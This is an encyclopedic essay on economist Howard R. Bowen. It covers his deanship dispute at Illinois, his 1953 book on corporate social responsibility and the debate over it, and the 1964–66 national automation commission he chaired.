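# Howard R. Bowen: economist, university president and chair of the US automation commission of 1964–66

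## Bowen's career, from economist to university president

Howard Rothmann Bowen (1908–1989) was an American economist who spent about twenty years running colleges and universities. He was president of Grinnell College from 1955 to 1964 and of the University of Iowa from 1964 to 1969, and he headed the Claremont University Center in California from 1970 to 1974. While at Iowa, he also chaired the national commission that reported to President Lyndon Johnson and Congress in February 1966 on automation and jobs.

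Bowen is best known today for *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* (1953), a book about what business leaders owe to society. Scholars of corporate social responsibility (companies' obligations beyond profit and legal compliance) regard it as the founding text of their field. It had been cited roughly 14,000 times by late 2023, according to Gond and Badih (2025) in *Making Better Uses of Classics*. Specialists in higher education know him for his books on what colleges cost and what they achieve.

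### Training, war work and Wall Street

Bowen came from Spokane, Washington, and earned his bachelor's degree in 1929 at the State College of Washington, now Washington State University. He did his graduate work during the worst of the Great Depression, finishing a master's degree in 1933 and a doctorate at the University of Iowa in 1935. In his memoir, *Academic Recollections* (1988), he named the Depression and Keynesian economics as influences on his view of the role of business.

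Sources disagree about where Bowen took his master's degree. The University of Iowa Libraries' *Howard Rothmann Bowen (1964-1969)* (2019) gives Iowa. So does SNAC's *Bowen, Howard Rothmann, 1908-*, an entry in a shared archival database, but it draws on the Iowa library's description and adds no independent support. Hutcheson's encyclopedia article *Bowen, Howard (1908–1989)* gives Washington State, as do Gond and Badih. The Iowa library's account carries some weight because Bowen was a graduate of the university, but none of these accounts cites a degree record.

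Bowen taught economics at Iowa from 1935 to 1942, with a break for postdoctoral study at Cambridge and the London School of Economics that began in 1937. Biographers differ on whether the break lasted one year or two. While in England, he became interested in the *General Theory*, which John Maynard Keynes of Cambridge had published in 1936.

Keynesian economics is the view that employment in the short run depends largely on aggregate demand, and that government can raise or lower that demand. Aggregate demand is the total that households, firms, governments and foreign buyers spend on an economy's goods and services. If firms lose confidence and stop ordering machines, the machine makers lay off workers, those workers buy less, and the shops they used to buy from lay off staff in turn. Keynes doubted the older theory that wages and prices would then fall until employers found it worth hiring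 everyone again, partly because cutting wages also cuts what workers can spend.

Keynes argued that a government can break the chain by spending more or taxing less, even if it has to borrow. Total spending can then rise by more than the government's first outlay. In the simplest version of the model, with no taxes, imports or price rises, if people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, one dollar of public spending leads to 1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 dollars of total spending. Because Keynes's theory supported running a deficit in a slump, it became a political matter in the United States as well as an academic one.

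Bowen left Iowa in 1942. He worked for the Department of Commerce and as chief economist to the tax committees of Congress, and he spent about two years as an economist at Irving Trust, a New York bank. The government work probably came first, though sources disagree. Hutcheson places the bank first, from 1942 to 1945, and Congress second. The University of Iowa Libraries places the government work during the war and the bank from 1945, and the University of Illinois Department of Economics gives the same order. The Los Angeles Times obituary, *Howard R. Bowen; Former Claremont University Center Chancellor*, places him at the congressional committee in 1944, which conflicts with Hutcheson's dates.

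### The dispute at Illinois

In 1947 the University of Illinois hired Bowen as dean of its business school, the College of Commerce and Business Administration. An acting dean had run the college for five years. In 1944 the trustees had asked for "an outstanding man, not at present on the University staff", as the university's president, George Stoddard, recalled in the board's minutes, *Meeting of the Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois* (1950). Stoddard was expanding the whole university and wanted better scholars as well as more of them. The faculty doubled after the war, according to the University of Illinois Library's *The Rise and Fall of President George D. Stoddard*.

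Bowen set out to make the college one of the country's leading centers for economics. He appointed Everett Hagen to head the department and recruited young economists, among them Franco Modigliani and Leonid Hurwicz, who later won Nobel Prizes in 1985 and 2007. He also made research count toward promotion. Many of the older professors had built their careers on teaching, and they resisted the change and the Keynesian economics that several of the newcomers brought.

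The break came in the spring of 1950, when Ralph Blodgett, a conservative economist who had taught at Illinois since 1937, resigned for a slightly better-paid job at the University of Florida. His colleague and friend Donald Kemmerer said that Bowen and Hagen had forced him out because of his views. In a survey of academic freedom cases that June, the Harvard Crimson found that Illinois was the only one in which conservatives accused liberals of violating their rights.

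Kemmerer's side could point to the treatment of Blodgett. Since Bowen's and Hagen's arrival, Blodgett had lost two of his main courses to professors whom Bowen had hired. His textbooks, once used in classes with 2,100 students, were now used in classes with 30. According to the University of Illinois Department of Economics, Bowen had reduced Blodgett's teaching without consulting him, and Hagen said nobody had tried to keep him because he did not use "new tools of analysis". Kemmerer accused the dean of "gross maladministration" and complained that teaching had shifted from free enterprise to government controls and deficit spending, as Strawhecker reported in *Economics Causes Uproar at Illinois* (1950). Some of the older men complained more crudely of "New Deal pinkos", referring to Franklin Roosevelt's program of public spending and regulation in the 1930s.

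The complaint holds even if there was no plot. A professor's freedom to teach as he sees fit is worth little if the dean can assign his students to someone else. Method and doctrine were also hard to separate in 1950, because much of the newer analysis was Keynesian. A dean who hired strictly on technique could still have changed the department's political outlook, and a professor who lost influence as a result would have had trouble telling whether the dean's motive was political.

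Bowen denied that politics had anything to do with Blodgett's departure and asked for an inquiry. His best defense was that he had accepted the job of building the stronger college the trustees and the president wanted, and a dean could not do that without deciding who taught the main courses. He could also show results. Stoddard told the trustees that letters from Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other universities attested to a "remarkable improvement" in the economics department's standing. The college had strengthened its graduate work, including a doctorate in business, and had started a service for businessmen that ran 40 conferences and 23 extension courses in two and a half years. That service was also evidence against the charge of hostility to free enterprise. Thirteen graduate students wrote to the student newspaper that they had seen no departmental attempt at indoctrination. In his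 memoir, Bowen wrote that the charges had "no validity whatever" and that his opponents used them to make Keynesianism look related to Communism.

On May 18, 1950, the provost appointed three faculty members to find out whether anyone had violated academic freedom. Blodgett's supporters objected that the case belonged to the University Senate's committee on academic freedom. The appointees' 14-page report, which everyone called the Harno report, dealt mostly with whether academic freedom had been violated. The three concluded that the issue "did not involve a question of academic freedom" and that the economists, young and old, were "predominantly conservative". They attributed the trouble to administration and human relations.

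The report cleared Bowen of political persecution but left open whether he had run the college well, and his opponents turned to that question. Late in June the elected members of the college's executive committee, a faculty body that advised the dean, complained orally to Stoddard and ended by accusing Bowen of a lack of integrity. Stoddard thought the evidence did not support this accusation, and the college's advisory committee later recommended that the accusers withdraw it. The remaining complaints concerned tactless remarks, personal criticisms, slights "real or imagined" and lapses of memory. Stoddard also thought the executive committee had exceeded its powers and failed to represent the faculty's divided opinions. Over the summer the provost, the dean and the executive committee drew up a plan for working together, but the committee then declined to ratify it.

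By this time the quarrel had spread well beyond the college. Kemmerer's group regularly took its grievances to the local *News-Gazette*, which was cool toward the outsiders Bowen had hired. Legislators warned Stoddard that if he did not clean things up, they might come after him. The political climate made these warnings credible. Republicans dominated the legislature, and Lenski's *Resistance to McCarthyism at the University of Illinois* (1989) describes how Representative Charles Clabaugh had won passage of a 1947 law that barred "subversive" organizations from using university facilities. In 1950 the former football star Harold "Red" Grange was elected to the university's board after promising to purge campus radicals.

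On October 25, 1950, State Senator Everett Peters telegraphed the University of Illinois trustees, urging them to hear Bowen and the faculty committee soon and decide promptly so that the university's friends could "present a united front in the Legislature". The minutes of the board's meeting the next day reproduce his message. Peters made no threat, but at that meeting the trustees approved a request to the state for $39.58 million in new buildings and improvements, which legislators would have to vote for.

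Stoddard, the president of the University of Illinois Board of Trustees and three trustees met Peters on November 17, along with Clabaugh, another representative and a representative-elect. The same day, the board's executive committee resolved to hold an open hearing, which the board held in a Chicago hotel on November 24. The opponents' spokesman spoke first and Bowen second. Bowen's supporters predicted that the college would decline quickly without him. His opponents blamed most of the trouble on his deficiencies and said that removing him would solve it. Bowen asked for an early decision.

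He got one on December 28. The executive committee of the University Council, a group of deans and professors who advised the president, recommended against a new term, and so did the college's advisory committee. Stoddard followed their advice. Bowen resigned as dean, effective January 1, 1951, and asked to stay on as a professor of economics. He accepted the decision "in good grace", but in his letter he refused to condone "the false ideological issues, and the extraneous and improper pressures" behind the campaign against him. In the report that ended Bowen's deanship, Stoddard told the trustees that the college contained no Communists and that he had no evidence of indoctrination. He also proposed to ask the elected members of the college's executive committee to resign from it and stay off for a year.

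Nobody gained much from the conflict, and many of Bowen's young recruits left soon afterward. Grange, who had not been on the board for the December vote, had taken his seat by May 1951, when the trustees met with the professor leading the search for a new dean (University of Illinois Board of Trustees, 1951). Stoddard resigned in 1953 after the trustees passed a vote of no confidence in him. By then he had also been in a dispute over krebiozen, an experimental cancer drug.

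Historians have mostly sided with Bowen. Winton Solberg and Robert Tomilson, who wrote the standard account in 1997, called the affair "academic McCarthyism", after Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged communists. Weintraub's *McCarthyism and the Mathematization of Economics* (2016) refers to the "infamous harassment and purge" at Illinois and cites Modigliani's recollection of attacks on Bowen and on foreigners, whom the accusers assumed to be communist sympathizers. There was hostility to Keynes outside Illinois too. *The "Textbook Controversy"* recounts how political pressure had already suppressed Lorie Tarshis's *The Elements of Economics* (1947), the first Keynesian textbook published in the United States.

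The historians' label fits the outside pressure better than the internal quarrel. The Harno committee found a breakdown in management, and the two bodies that advised against Bowen had not endorsed the political charges. But the president supported Bowen for most of 1950, and complaints about courses and manners probably would not have forced him out without the newspaper and the legislators.

Sources disagree about when Bowen resigned as dean and when he left Illinois. Hutcheson has him resigning as dean in 1952, and Gond and Badih have him at Williams College from 1950. The trustees' minutes assign him teaching and research at Illinois from January 1951, which rules out the first date and makes the second very unlikely. According to both the Illinois department and the Iowa archive, he left the university in 1952.

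### Williams, Grinnell and Iowa

Other economists did not hold the affair against Bowen. He was president of the American Finance Association in 1950, and when he attended the economists' annual meeting in Chicago that year, the audience gave him a standing ovation. Two Harvard economists, Edward Mason and John Kenneth Galbraith, helped him get a professorship at Williams, a small liberal arts college in Massachusetts. In the early 1950s he worked on an assessment of Soviet productivity for the CIA and wrote the 1953 book, which a Protestant church body had commissioned. He enjoyed the well-prepared students at Williams but preferred administration to teaching, and in 1955 he went back to Iowa as president of Grinnell, another liberal arts college.

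Hutcheson credits Bowen with raising Grinnell's enrollment, its endowment and the quality of its students and faculty, and with helping to make it a college of national stature. Hutcheson gives no figures, so the size of these changes is hard to judge. *President Howard Bowen & Corporate Social Responsibility* (Caulkins, 2013) reports the recollections of Waldo Walker, Bowen's associate dean, who thought Bowen was probably responsible, at least in part, for ending the economics department's focus on business. Walker also remembered him as a champion of the liberal arts across the campus. This is curious because Bowen had written a book on businessmen. He seems not to have talked about the book at Grinnell, since George Drake, a student in those years and later president of the college, could not recall hearing about its subject. Walker also spoke of Bowen's "rather Spartan perspective about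 college education", while a physicist who arrived as a new teacher remembered him as kind and welcoming.

In 1964 Bowen became the fourteenth president of the State University of Iowa, where he had earned his doctorate and held his first teaching job. According to Hutcheson, he persuaded the legislature and the governor to change the name to the University of Iowa. Enrollment, buildings and the budget grew considerably over the next five years, though Hutcheson gives no totals.

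These were also years of protest over the Vietnam War and racism, and Bowen called in local and state police to put down demonstrations at Iowa. Hutcheson records his reasons but not the students' reply. Protesters on American campuses commonly objected that a university ought to settle disputes by argument, that an arrest turns a political objection into a crime, and that an administration calling for order is taking sides when the protest concerns its own conduct, such as admitting military recruiters. A president could answer that he was responsible for everyone on campus, including students who wanted to get to class. Bowen looked back on the decision as difficult but necessary. He tried to keep talking to the protesters and invited some of them to his home. Whether he used more force than he needed depends on what happened at each demonstration, which Hutcheson does not describe.

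### Claremont

Bowen had decided that five years in the post was enough. In 1969 he and his wife, Lois, moved to California, where he became professor of economics at the Claremont Graduate School. His return to scholarship lasted one year. In the spring of 1970 the president of the Claremont University Center resigned. The center coordinated a group of independent colleges, and its board asked Bowen to fill in for a year. Talks about reorganizing the center then led to his appointment as chancellor from 1971.

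The job frustrated him because it gave him much less authority than he had held at Grinnell or Iowa, as the colleges in the group largely ran themselves. In 1973 he asked for and got release from half his duties, and in 1974 he gave up the chancellorship and returned to the faculty full time as professor of economics and education. He was then in his mid-sixties and had not yet published the books on higher education that made his later reputation.

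The University of Illinois gave him an honorary doctorate in 1975, 25 years after removing him as dean. That year he was also president of the American Association for Higher Education, and he later headed the Western Economic Association and the Association for the Study of Higher Education. He retired from teaching in 1984, published his memoir in 1988 and died in Claremont on December 22, 1989, at 81.

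## What Bowen thought business owes society

### A commission from the churches

Bowen was commissioned to write *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* for a study of ethics and economic life. The Federal Council of the Churches of Christ in America, a federation of mostly Protestant denominations, began the three-year study in 1949. Acquier and Gond (2007) write in *Aux sources de la responsabilité sociale de l'entreprise* that the council wanted Protestants to have a body of teaching on the economy comparable to the papal encyclicals, the letters in which popes set out Catholic doctrine. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the study. Morie, in *Religion and Morality During the Early Cold War*, links the foundation's interest in moral values to the war, the atomic bomb and the growth of government and large firms.

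The study produced six books. Bowen was general consultant to the series, wrote one volume alone and co-wrote another. The churches did not adopt the series as doctrine. The National Council of Churches, which had absorbed the Federal Council, held each contributor responsible for his own chapter, according to *National Council Economics* (2014), a review of the companion volume *Goals of Economic Life*.

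Bowen drew on businessmen's speeches and publications, opinion surveys, mail questionnaires and interviews, and compared what executives said with what Protestant thinkers had written. He also knew the literature on cooperation between unions and managers. Marens (2007), in *The Hollowing Out of Corporate Social Responsibility*, traces much of the book to that literature and notes that Bowen himself said calls for businessmen to share their power went back some fifty years. In his memoir, Bowen named an uncle, an itinerant laborer active in the radical union Industrial Workers of the World, as one of the greatest influences on his life.

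### An obligation and a theory

Early in the book, Bowen defined the social responsibilities of businessmen as their obligations to adopt policies and make decisions that are "desirable in terms of the objectives and values of our society", as Caulkins quotes him. He thought businessmen could criticize those values, and perhaps ought to because they had so much influence. But they could not disregard accepted values or put their own above them.

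Bowen's doctrine of social responsibility was that businessmen's voluntary acceptance of these obligations was, or might be, a practical way to solve economic problems and reach society's economic goals. Someone can agree that businessmen have these obligations but doubt that accepting them would have those results, just as someone can think the rich ought to give to charity without believing that charity will end poverty.

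### From economic goals to a middle way

Bowen judged an economy by the goals of the society it served, including growth, freedom and social justice. He thought the American economy fell short, listing instability, insecurity, injustice and a lack of satisfaction among its problems. Markets can leave such problems unsolved because a firm's accounts record only what the firm pays and receives. If a company closes a plant in a slump, it saves the wages, but the local shops lose customers and the town loses taxes.

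Bowen thought society allowed businessmen to make their own decisions because it expected to benefit, not because they had a natural right to run their firms as they pleased. If people came to feel they were not benefiting, businessmen would have to change their conduct or accept controls.

Many executives had begun to say similar things. Bowen listed more than a hundred of them in an appendix and gave three reasons for their concern: they had been forced into it, they had been persuaded, and conditions had become favorable.

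The pressure came from the previous decades of depression, war, inflation, social unrest and a worldwide trend toward public ownership, according to Bowen (1952) in *How Public Spirited Is American Business?*, an article that previewed the book. Businessmen had concluded that private enterprise would keep its freedom only if it served society better than the alternatives. Persuasion worked more slowly, as executives absorbed the values of their society. Management was also becoming a profession with its own schools. The United States had 14 business schools in 1910 and 183 by 1925, according to Acquier and Gond.

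The favorable condition was the separation of ownership and control. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that shareholders in large American corporations had become passive investors with little say in how managers ran the companies. Shareholders had little reason to intervene, because someone who owns one ten-thousandth of a company and spends a month correcting a bad decision gets only one ten-thousandth of the benefit. Managers therefore had room to consider employees, customers and the public as well as shareholders. Bowen viewed this development rather favorably, but EBSCO, a reference publisher, cites Adam Smith's warning that people who manage other people's money are unlikely to take full care of it.

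Bowen described the American economy of the 1950s as a "mixed economy" or "welfare capitalism", somewhere between laissez-faire (leaving business alone) and socialism. Voluntary responsibility might keep it there by correcting the social failures of free markets while leaving decisions with thousands of separate firms. He also gave businessmen a selfish reason to agree, warning that their freedom "would hardly be permitted to continue without some assumption of social responsibility". This warning works only if businessmen believe that the government will act, so the voluntary system depends partly on the threat of the controls it is supposed to make unnecessary.

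### Conditions and proposals

Bowen did not expect that urging businessmen to act responsibly would be enough. He said the doctrine's success would depend on seven things: the attitudes of businessmen, the attitudes of the public, a clear definition of responsibilities, the scope and strictness of standards, technical knowledge, agreement on ends, and profits. He thought it unlikely that all seven conditions would be fully met. The public in particular had to settle on standards, insist that businessmen follow them, and penalize those who did not.

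Bowen pictured a large company at the center of widening circles. Employees were closest, followed by shareholders, customers and suppliers, then the local community, then competitors, and finally the general public. Management scholars later called such groups stakeholders, but Gond and Badih note that Bowen did not use the word.

His proposals included changing who sat on company boards, educating managers differently and introducing social audits, which would examine a company's effects on society as a financial audit examines its accounts. He also considered giving workers a part in management. In one chapter he assessed the Industry Council Plan, a proposal by Catholic writers to bring different social groups into economic decisions across a whole industry. An industry-wide body could help with a problem that no single firm can solve, because a standard that binds every competitor puts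 none of them at a disadvantage. But competitors who meet to agree on standards can also agree to keep prices up.

Caulkins quotes a list of broader objectives from the end of the book, including codes of practice against unfair competition, advertising that serves consumers, and a joint effort with labor, the community and government to moderate the business cycle. No company could do the last of these alone, which fits Bowen's Keynesian training.

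### The objections

Bowen gave a chapter to criticisms of the doctrine. One of the oldest is that competition leaves a businessman no choice. According to the abstract of *The responsibilities of a businessman*, he must buy at the lowest price he can and sell at the highest. Suppose a firm in a perfectly competitive market sells its product for $10 and has costs of $10, including a normal return to investors. If it spends another 20 cents per unit on a good cause, it loses money on every sale and eventually closes.

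Bowen replied that most American corporations had some monopoly power, so the textbook model did not describe them. A firm that can charge $11 for the same product can afford the 20 cents. He also argued that companies produce working conditions as well as goods, and that employees value those conditions. If better ventilation costs $100 a year per worker, and each worker would give up $150 in wages to have it, the firm can install it, cut each worker's pay by $125 and leave everyone better off.

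The monopoly argument is the stronger of the two, at least for the several hundred large corporations Bowen discussed in his 1952 article. It applies much less to a small shop with many rivals. The argument from working conditions shows that some responsible conduct is profitable, but a firm interested only in profit would install the ventilation anyway. It also doesn't cover people who have no bargain with the firm, such as residents downstream of its waste pipe.

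Another objection is that managers have no mandate to spend the owners' money on social causes. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in a 1970 *New York Times Magazine* article, which held that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Friedman saw an executive as the owners' employee, who should make as much money for them as law and ordinary ethical custom allow. He argued that an executive who spends their money on a social cause is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either, and that owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves.

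Bowen discussed at length a debate from the early 1930s between Berle and another law professor, Merrick Dodd, over whether managers should act as trustees for shareholders alone or for the wider community. The law did not clearly settle the question. Marens's claim that no American court in the twentieth century imposed narrow duties to shareholders on managers is too strong. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a special dividend and held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But Ford was then closely held, and American courts have generally given the managers of public companies wide discretion.

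Friedman's point about democracy is harder to answer than his point about ownership. Even some writers who sided with Bowen shared it. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, wrote in 1957 that managers remained "irresponsible oligarchs" however responsible they tried to be, because nobody outside the firm could hold them to account. Bowen's answer, so far as he had one, was to change who made the decisions and how. Broader boards, worker participation and public standards would give managers a mandate they otherwise lacked.

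Marens goes further and presents Bowen as a realist who did not trust managers to be the sole judges of the public good. Marens relies mainly on a passage in which Bowen described the businessman's idea of trusteeship as "the familiar but discredited doctrine of benevolent use of power". The passage comes from the chapter on Protestant views, so Bowen may have been summarizing the churches' criticism. Bowen's proposals for sharing power are better evidence of his own views.

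Theodore Levitt, who taught at the Harvard Business School, objected on different grounds in "The Dangers of Social Responsibility" (1958). He wanted a society with many separate centers of power, and feared what would happen if corporations took on the work of governments, churches and schools. He thought capitalism would be safe if it provided well, minded its own business and supported government in government's proper tasks. Bowen also worried about concentrated power, but he wanted other groups to take part in the firm's decisions. Levitt's objection is strongest against a benevolent company that shares no power, such as one that runs its town's housing and clinics as it sees fit.

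The doctrine can also serve as public relations, and Bowen supplied much of the early evidence for this. He found that executives and Protestant writers both spoke of stewardship, the idea that people hold property and power in trust for others. But the executives thought their first duty was to "sell" capitalism to the public. They rarely proposed to give up any authority, and they acted most readily where responsibility also helped the company. Bowen's remedy was to use social audits and public penalties, since both would test what companies did.

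The suspicion has lasted. Caulkins cites a *New York Times* report that the bank Goldman Sachs gave less than 1 percent of its pretax earnings to charity before the 2008 crash and more than 6 percent afterward. The increase looks like an attempt to repair the bank's reputation, although the percentage could also have risen because earnings fell.

Bowen's conclusions were more modest than the book's later fame suggests. He wrote that defining businessmen's responsibilities would take long and careful research, that there were important limits to what anyone could reasonably ask of companies, and that society could not solve its economic problems simply by handing them to business. Businessmen had little reason to take offense, and an executive of General Mills, the food company, reviewed the book more warmly than the left-leaning *Nation* did.

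### Second thoughts in 1978

Bowen returned to the subject in a 1978 essay subtitled "Twenty Years Later". Acquier and Gond report that he now considered wholly voluntary responsibility idealistic and suggested more binding measures. Baba, Moustaquim and Bégin (2016), in *Responsabilité sociale des entreprises*, also say that he criticized the book as idealistic and normative, but their account relies on Acquier and Gond. Marens quotes a few words from the essay, in which Bowen described businessmen's "undue power and influence" over government as a widespread concern.

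On this account, Bowen still thought businessmen had obligations but no longer trusted them to meet those obligations without pressure. This was a change of degree, since in 1953 he already wanted the public to penalize offenders. Concern about business influence over government also weakens his earlier argument, because the threat of regulation gives companies less reason to behave well if they can block it.

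### The "father of CSR"

Archie Carroll, a management scholar, proposed in 1999 that Bowen "should be called the 'Father of Corporate Social Responsibility'", and many authors have since repeated the title. Executives had debated the idea publicly since the 1920s, so Bowen did not invent it. He better deserves the title for giving later scholars a definition and a framework to build on.

Gond and Badih examined how far scholars had used Bowen's book. It had too many citations to read them all closely, so they took all the academic articles citing it that they could find up to 1970 and, for later years, only those in well-ranked journals. This gave them 435 citations in 320 articles. They read each citation in context and sorted it by purpose. About 65 percent of the articles used the book as a historical marker, for instance to date the beginning of the field. About 26 percent used it to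 argue a point and 24 percent to define a term. Some articles used it in more than one way, so the figures add up to more than 100 percent.

To measure depth, they scored each citation from 1 (a brief or generic mention) to 3 (a substantial discussion) and averaged the scores within each article. They scored breadth, also from 1 to 3, by counting the distinct topics an article took from the book.

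| Use of the book | Articles | Average depth | Average breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical marker only | 161 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Argument only | 55 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Definition only | 51 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| All articles, including mixed uses | 320 | 1.33 | 1.12 |

Most scholars mentioned Bowen in passing, and 249 of the 320 articles cited him only once. Scholars engaged with his work somewhat more deeply from the 1950s to the 1970s, when economists still discussed his reasoning, than after 1980, when citations multiplied.

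The method has some weaknesses. Gond and Badih left out four papers that cited the book more than five times, which excluded some of its most serious readers. But giving all four the top score would have raised the average depth only from 1.33 to about 1.35. The scores also depend on the judgment of two researchers, one of whom, Gond, wrote the introduction to the book's 2013 edition and has long urged scholars to read it more closely. And citations miss influence that authors do not acknowledge. In 1960 the management scholar Keith Davis put forward the "iron law of responsibility", which holds that businesses that do not use their power responsibly will face tighter regulation. Acquier and Gond find this law almost word for word in Bowen's introduction.

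Scholars may have cited the book superficially partly because copies were scarce. Before the 2013 reissue, a used hardback could cost more than $1,000, and Grinnell's only circulating copy had been borrowed four times since 1989. But the cheaper paperback has not obviously changed how scholars use the book. Gond and Badih found that recent articles mention a slightly wider range of its topics but don't discuss them in more depth.

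## How Bowen came to lead the automation commission, and what it concluded

### From the automation scare to a law

In the decade before 1964, many Americans came to believe that automatic machines were causing lasting unemployment. The unemployment rate was about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery ended with higher unemployment than the one before. By May 1961 the rate was 7.1 percent, according to a 2014 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

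John Snyder, president of the manufacturer U.S. Industries, said that automated machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week, or about two million a year. Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, found no reliable figures behind this claim. Between 1.5 and 2 million jobs did disappear each year, but many were lost because firms failed or customers switched brands, and the economy was creating more jobs than it lost.

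In 1963, Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed a commission to study workers who lost their jobs to automation and other economic changes, and Senator Philip Hart of Michigan proposed a separate one to study how new technology could meet community needs. Both bills appear in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing on the subject.

On March 9, 1964, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), President Johnson asked for a commission that would find ways to get the most from new technology with the least harm. Later that month the Ad Hoc Committee, a group of academics and activists, sent him *The Triple Revolution* (1964). They argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce so much with so few workers that jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and they wanted the government to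 guarantee everyone an income. The White House replied that the president had already asked for a commission.

Congress passed the bill on August 5, and Johnson signed it on August 19. *Public Law 88-444* (1964) combined the two senators' subjects, which is why the commission made recommendations on water pollution and housing as well as jobs. Congress allowed the commission up to $1 million and set a deadline of January 1, 1966, which the commission missed by a few weeks.

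### Bowen and the other members

Johnson appointed the members in December 1964, and the Senate approved them on January 27, 1965. All 14 had to come from outside the government, including at least four drawn equally from labor and management.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Business | Patrick Haggerty (Texas Instruments), Edwin Land (Polaroid), Philip Sporn (American Electric Power), Thomas Watson Jr. (IBM) |
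| Labor unions | Joseph Beirne (Communications Workers), Albert Hayes (Machinists), Walter Reuther (United Automobile Workers) |
| Universities | Howard Bowen (economist, Iowa), Robert Solow (economist, MIT), Daniel Bell (sociologist, Columbia), Benjamin Aaron (labor lawyer, UCLA) |
| Other | Anna Rosenberg Hoffman (consultant), Robert Ryan (regional development, Pittsburgh), Whitney Young Jr. (National Urban League) |

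No known document explains why Johnson chose Bowen as chairman. The University of Iowa Libraries holds three cassettes of an interview that Bowen gave on February 6, 1977, which may contain his own account. His record suggests some reasons, but these are inferences. He had worked for the Commerce Department and the tax committees of Congress, so he knew how Washington set economic policy. He represented neither a company nor a union, and he had written about what each could expect of the other. He was also a Keynesian, and the administration had just cut taxes to raise aggregate demand. He was appointed around the time that Iowa inaugurated him as president, on December 5, according to SNAC.

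The members met for two days a month from January 1965. They heard witnesses and commissioned studies from outside experts. Garth Mangum led their staff, and he and Bowen later published a commercial edition of the commission's work, *Automation and Economic Progress* (Bowen and Mangum, 1966). Around the time of the first formal meeting, Bell told Robinson that "nobody knows a damn thing" about the effects of automation. Snyder, an original member, died in April 1965. His replacement, Watson, took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them.

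The members tried to reach general agreement, and those who objected to a point could add a signed comment. Reuther and the other union leaders, joined by Hoffman and Young, complained that the report lacked urgency. Sporn and Haggerty thought it gave technology too little credit.

Agreement among such different people is some evidence for their conclusions. But Bowen and Solow were the only economists on the commission, and both already believed that weak demand caused most unemployment. Solow had worked for President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, which had taken that position in 1961. The administration was seeking help from economists with this view, as McGee describes in *Confronting Automation*, and it appointed none who disagreed.

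### The demand arithmetic

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. The commission first asked whether technology was advancing faster than before. It could not measure this directly, so it used output per hour worked. In the private economy, output per hour had grown about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and it grew 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from farming. Excluding farms, the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

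The commission also looked at how long inventions took to reach the market. In a study of 20 major innovations, Frank Lynn found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The sample was small, but even 14 years is longer than the decade the commission had to consider. The commission concluded that most inventions that would matter by 1975 were already recognizable, and that no sharp break was likely before then.

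The next step was to work out how fast the economy had to grow to keep people employed. If each worker produces more, the same output needs fewer workers. If the labor force also grows, the economy needs still more output to employ the newcomers. A fall in average working hours offsets part of this, because it spreads the work among more people. Unemployment therefore stays level only when

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labor force − fall in hours worked.

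The commission expected output per hour in the whole economy, including government, to grow about 2.8 percent a year over the following decade. (Bowen's introduction gave a rounder figure of about 3 percent, but that described the private economy since 1947.) It expected the labor force to grow about 1.9 percent a year, and hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Output therefore had to grow about 4.35 percent a year (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.35) to keep unemployment from rising, a rate the commission gave as "in excess of 4 percent". The economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long. At that rate, on the commission's assumptions, unemployment would rise by almost one percentage point a year.

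The commission explained the 1950s in the same way. Output grew 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953, and unemployment was 2.9 percent at the end of that period. From 1953 to 1960 growth slowed to 2.4 percent while the labor force grew faster, and unemployment rose to 5.6 percent. After 1960 growth recovered to about 4.6 percent, and unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment on "passive public policy".

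The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused the slow growth or how easily the government could have ended it. The commission was probably too optimistic on the second point. It calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960, provided that productivity had grown no faster than it did. But productivity usually grows faster when demand rises, because firms first make fuller use of the staff they have. In 1962 the economist Arthur Okun estimated that output had to rise by about 3 percent to reduce unemployment by one percentage point. On his estimate, the economy would have needed about 1.2 percentage points more growth a year, three times the commission's figure. Total growth would then have been 3.6 percent a year, which was still achievable.

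### Killingsworth and structural unemployment

The main rival explanation was structural unemployment, joblessness that persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the available jobs. Its best-known advocate was Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, who testified in 1963 to the same Senate subcommittee that later considered the commission bill. He argued that automation and changes in what people bought had shifted employers' demand toward college graduates and away from workers with little schooling. Since 1950, unemployment had fallen among male college graduates and risen among men who had not finished high school, though the overall rate had hardly changed.

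If Killingsworth was right, a tax cut would not solve the problem. As spending rose, firms would run short of engineers and technicians, and wages and prices would start to climb while laborers were still out of work. He also pointed out that official unemployment figures exclude people who have given up looking for a job, and so understated joblessness among the least educated.

The commission answered by comparing the labor market to a line of workers, with those employers most want at the front. Employers hire from the front until they have enough people. If there are ten workers and eight jobs, the two at the back will probably have the least schooling, but schooling is not the reason there are only eight jobs. If one of them gets a diploma and moves up the line, someone else is left without work. If demand rises and employers need ten workers, all ten get hired.

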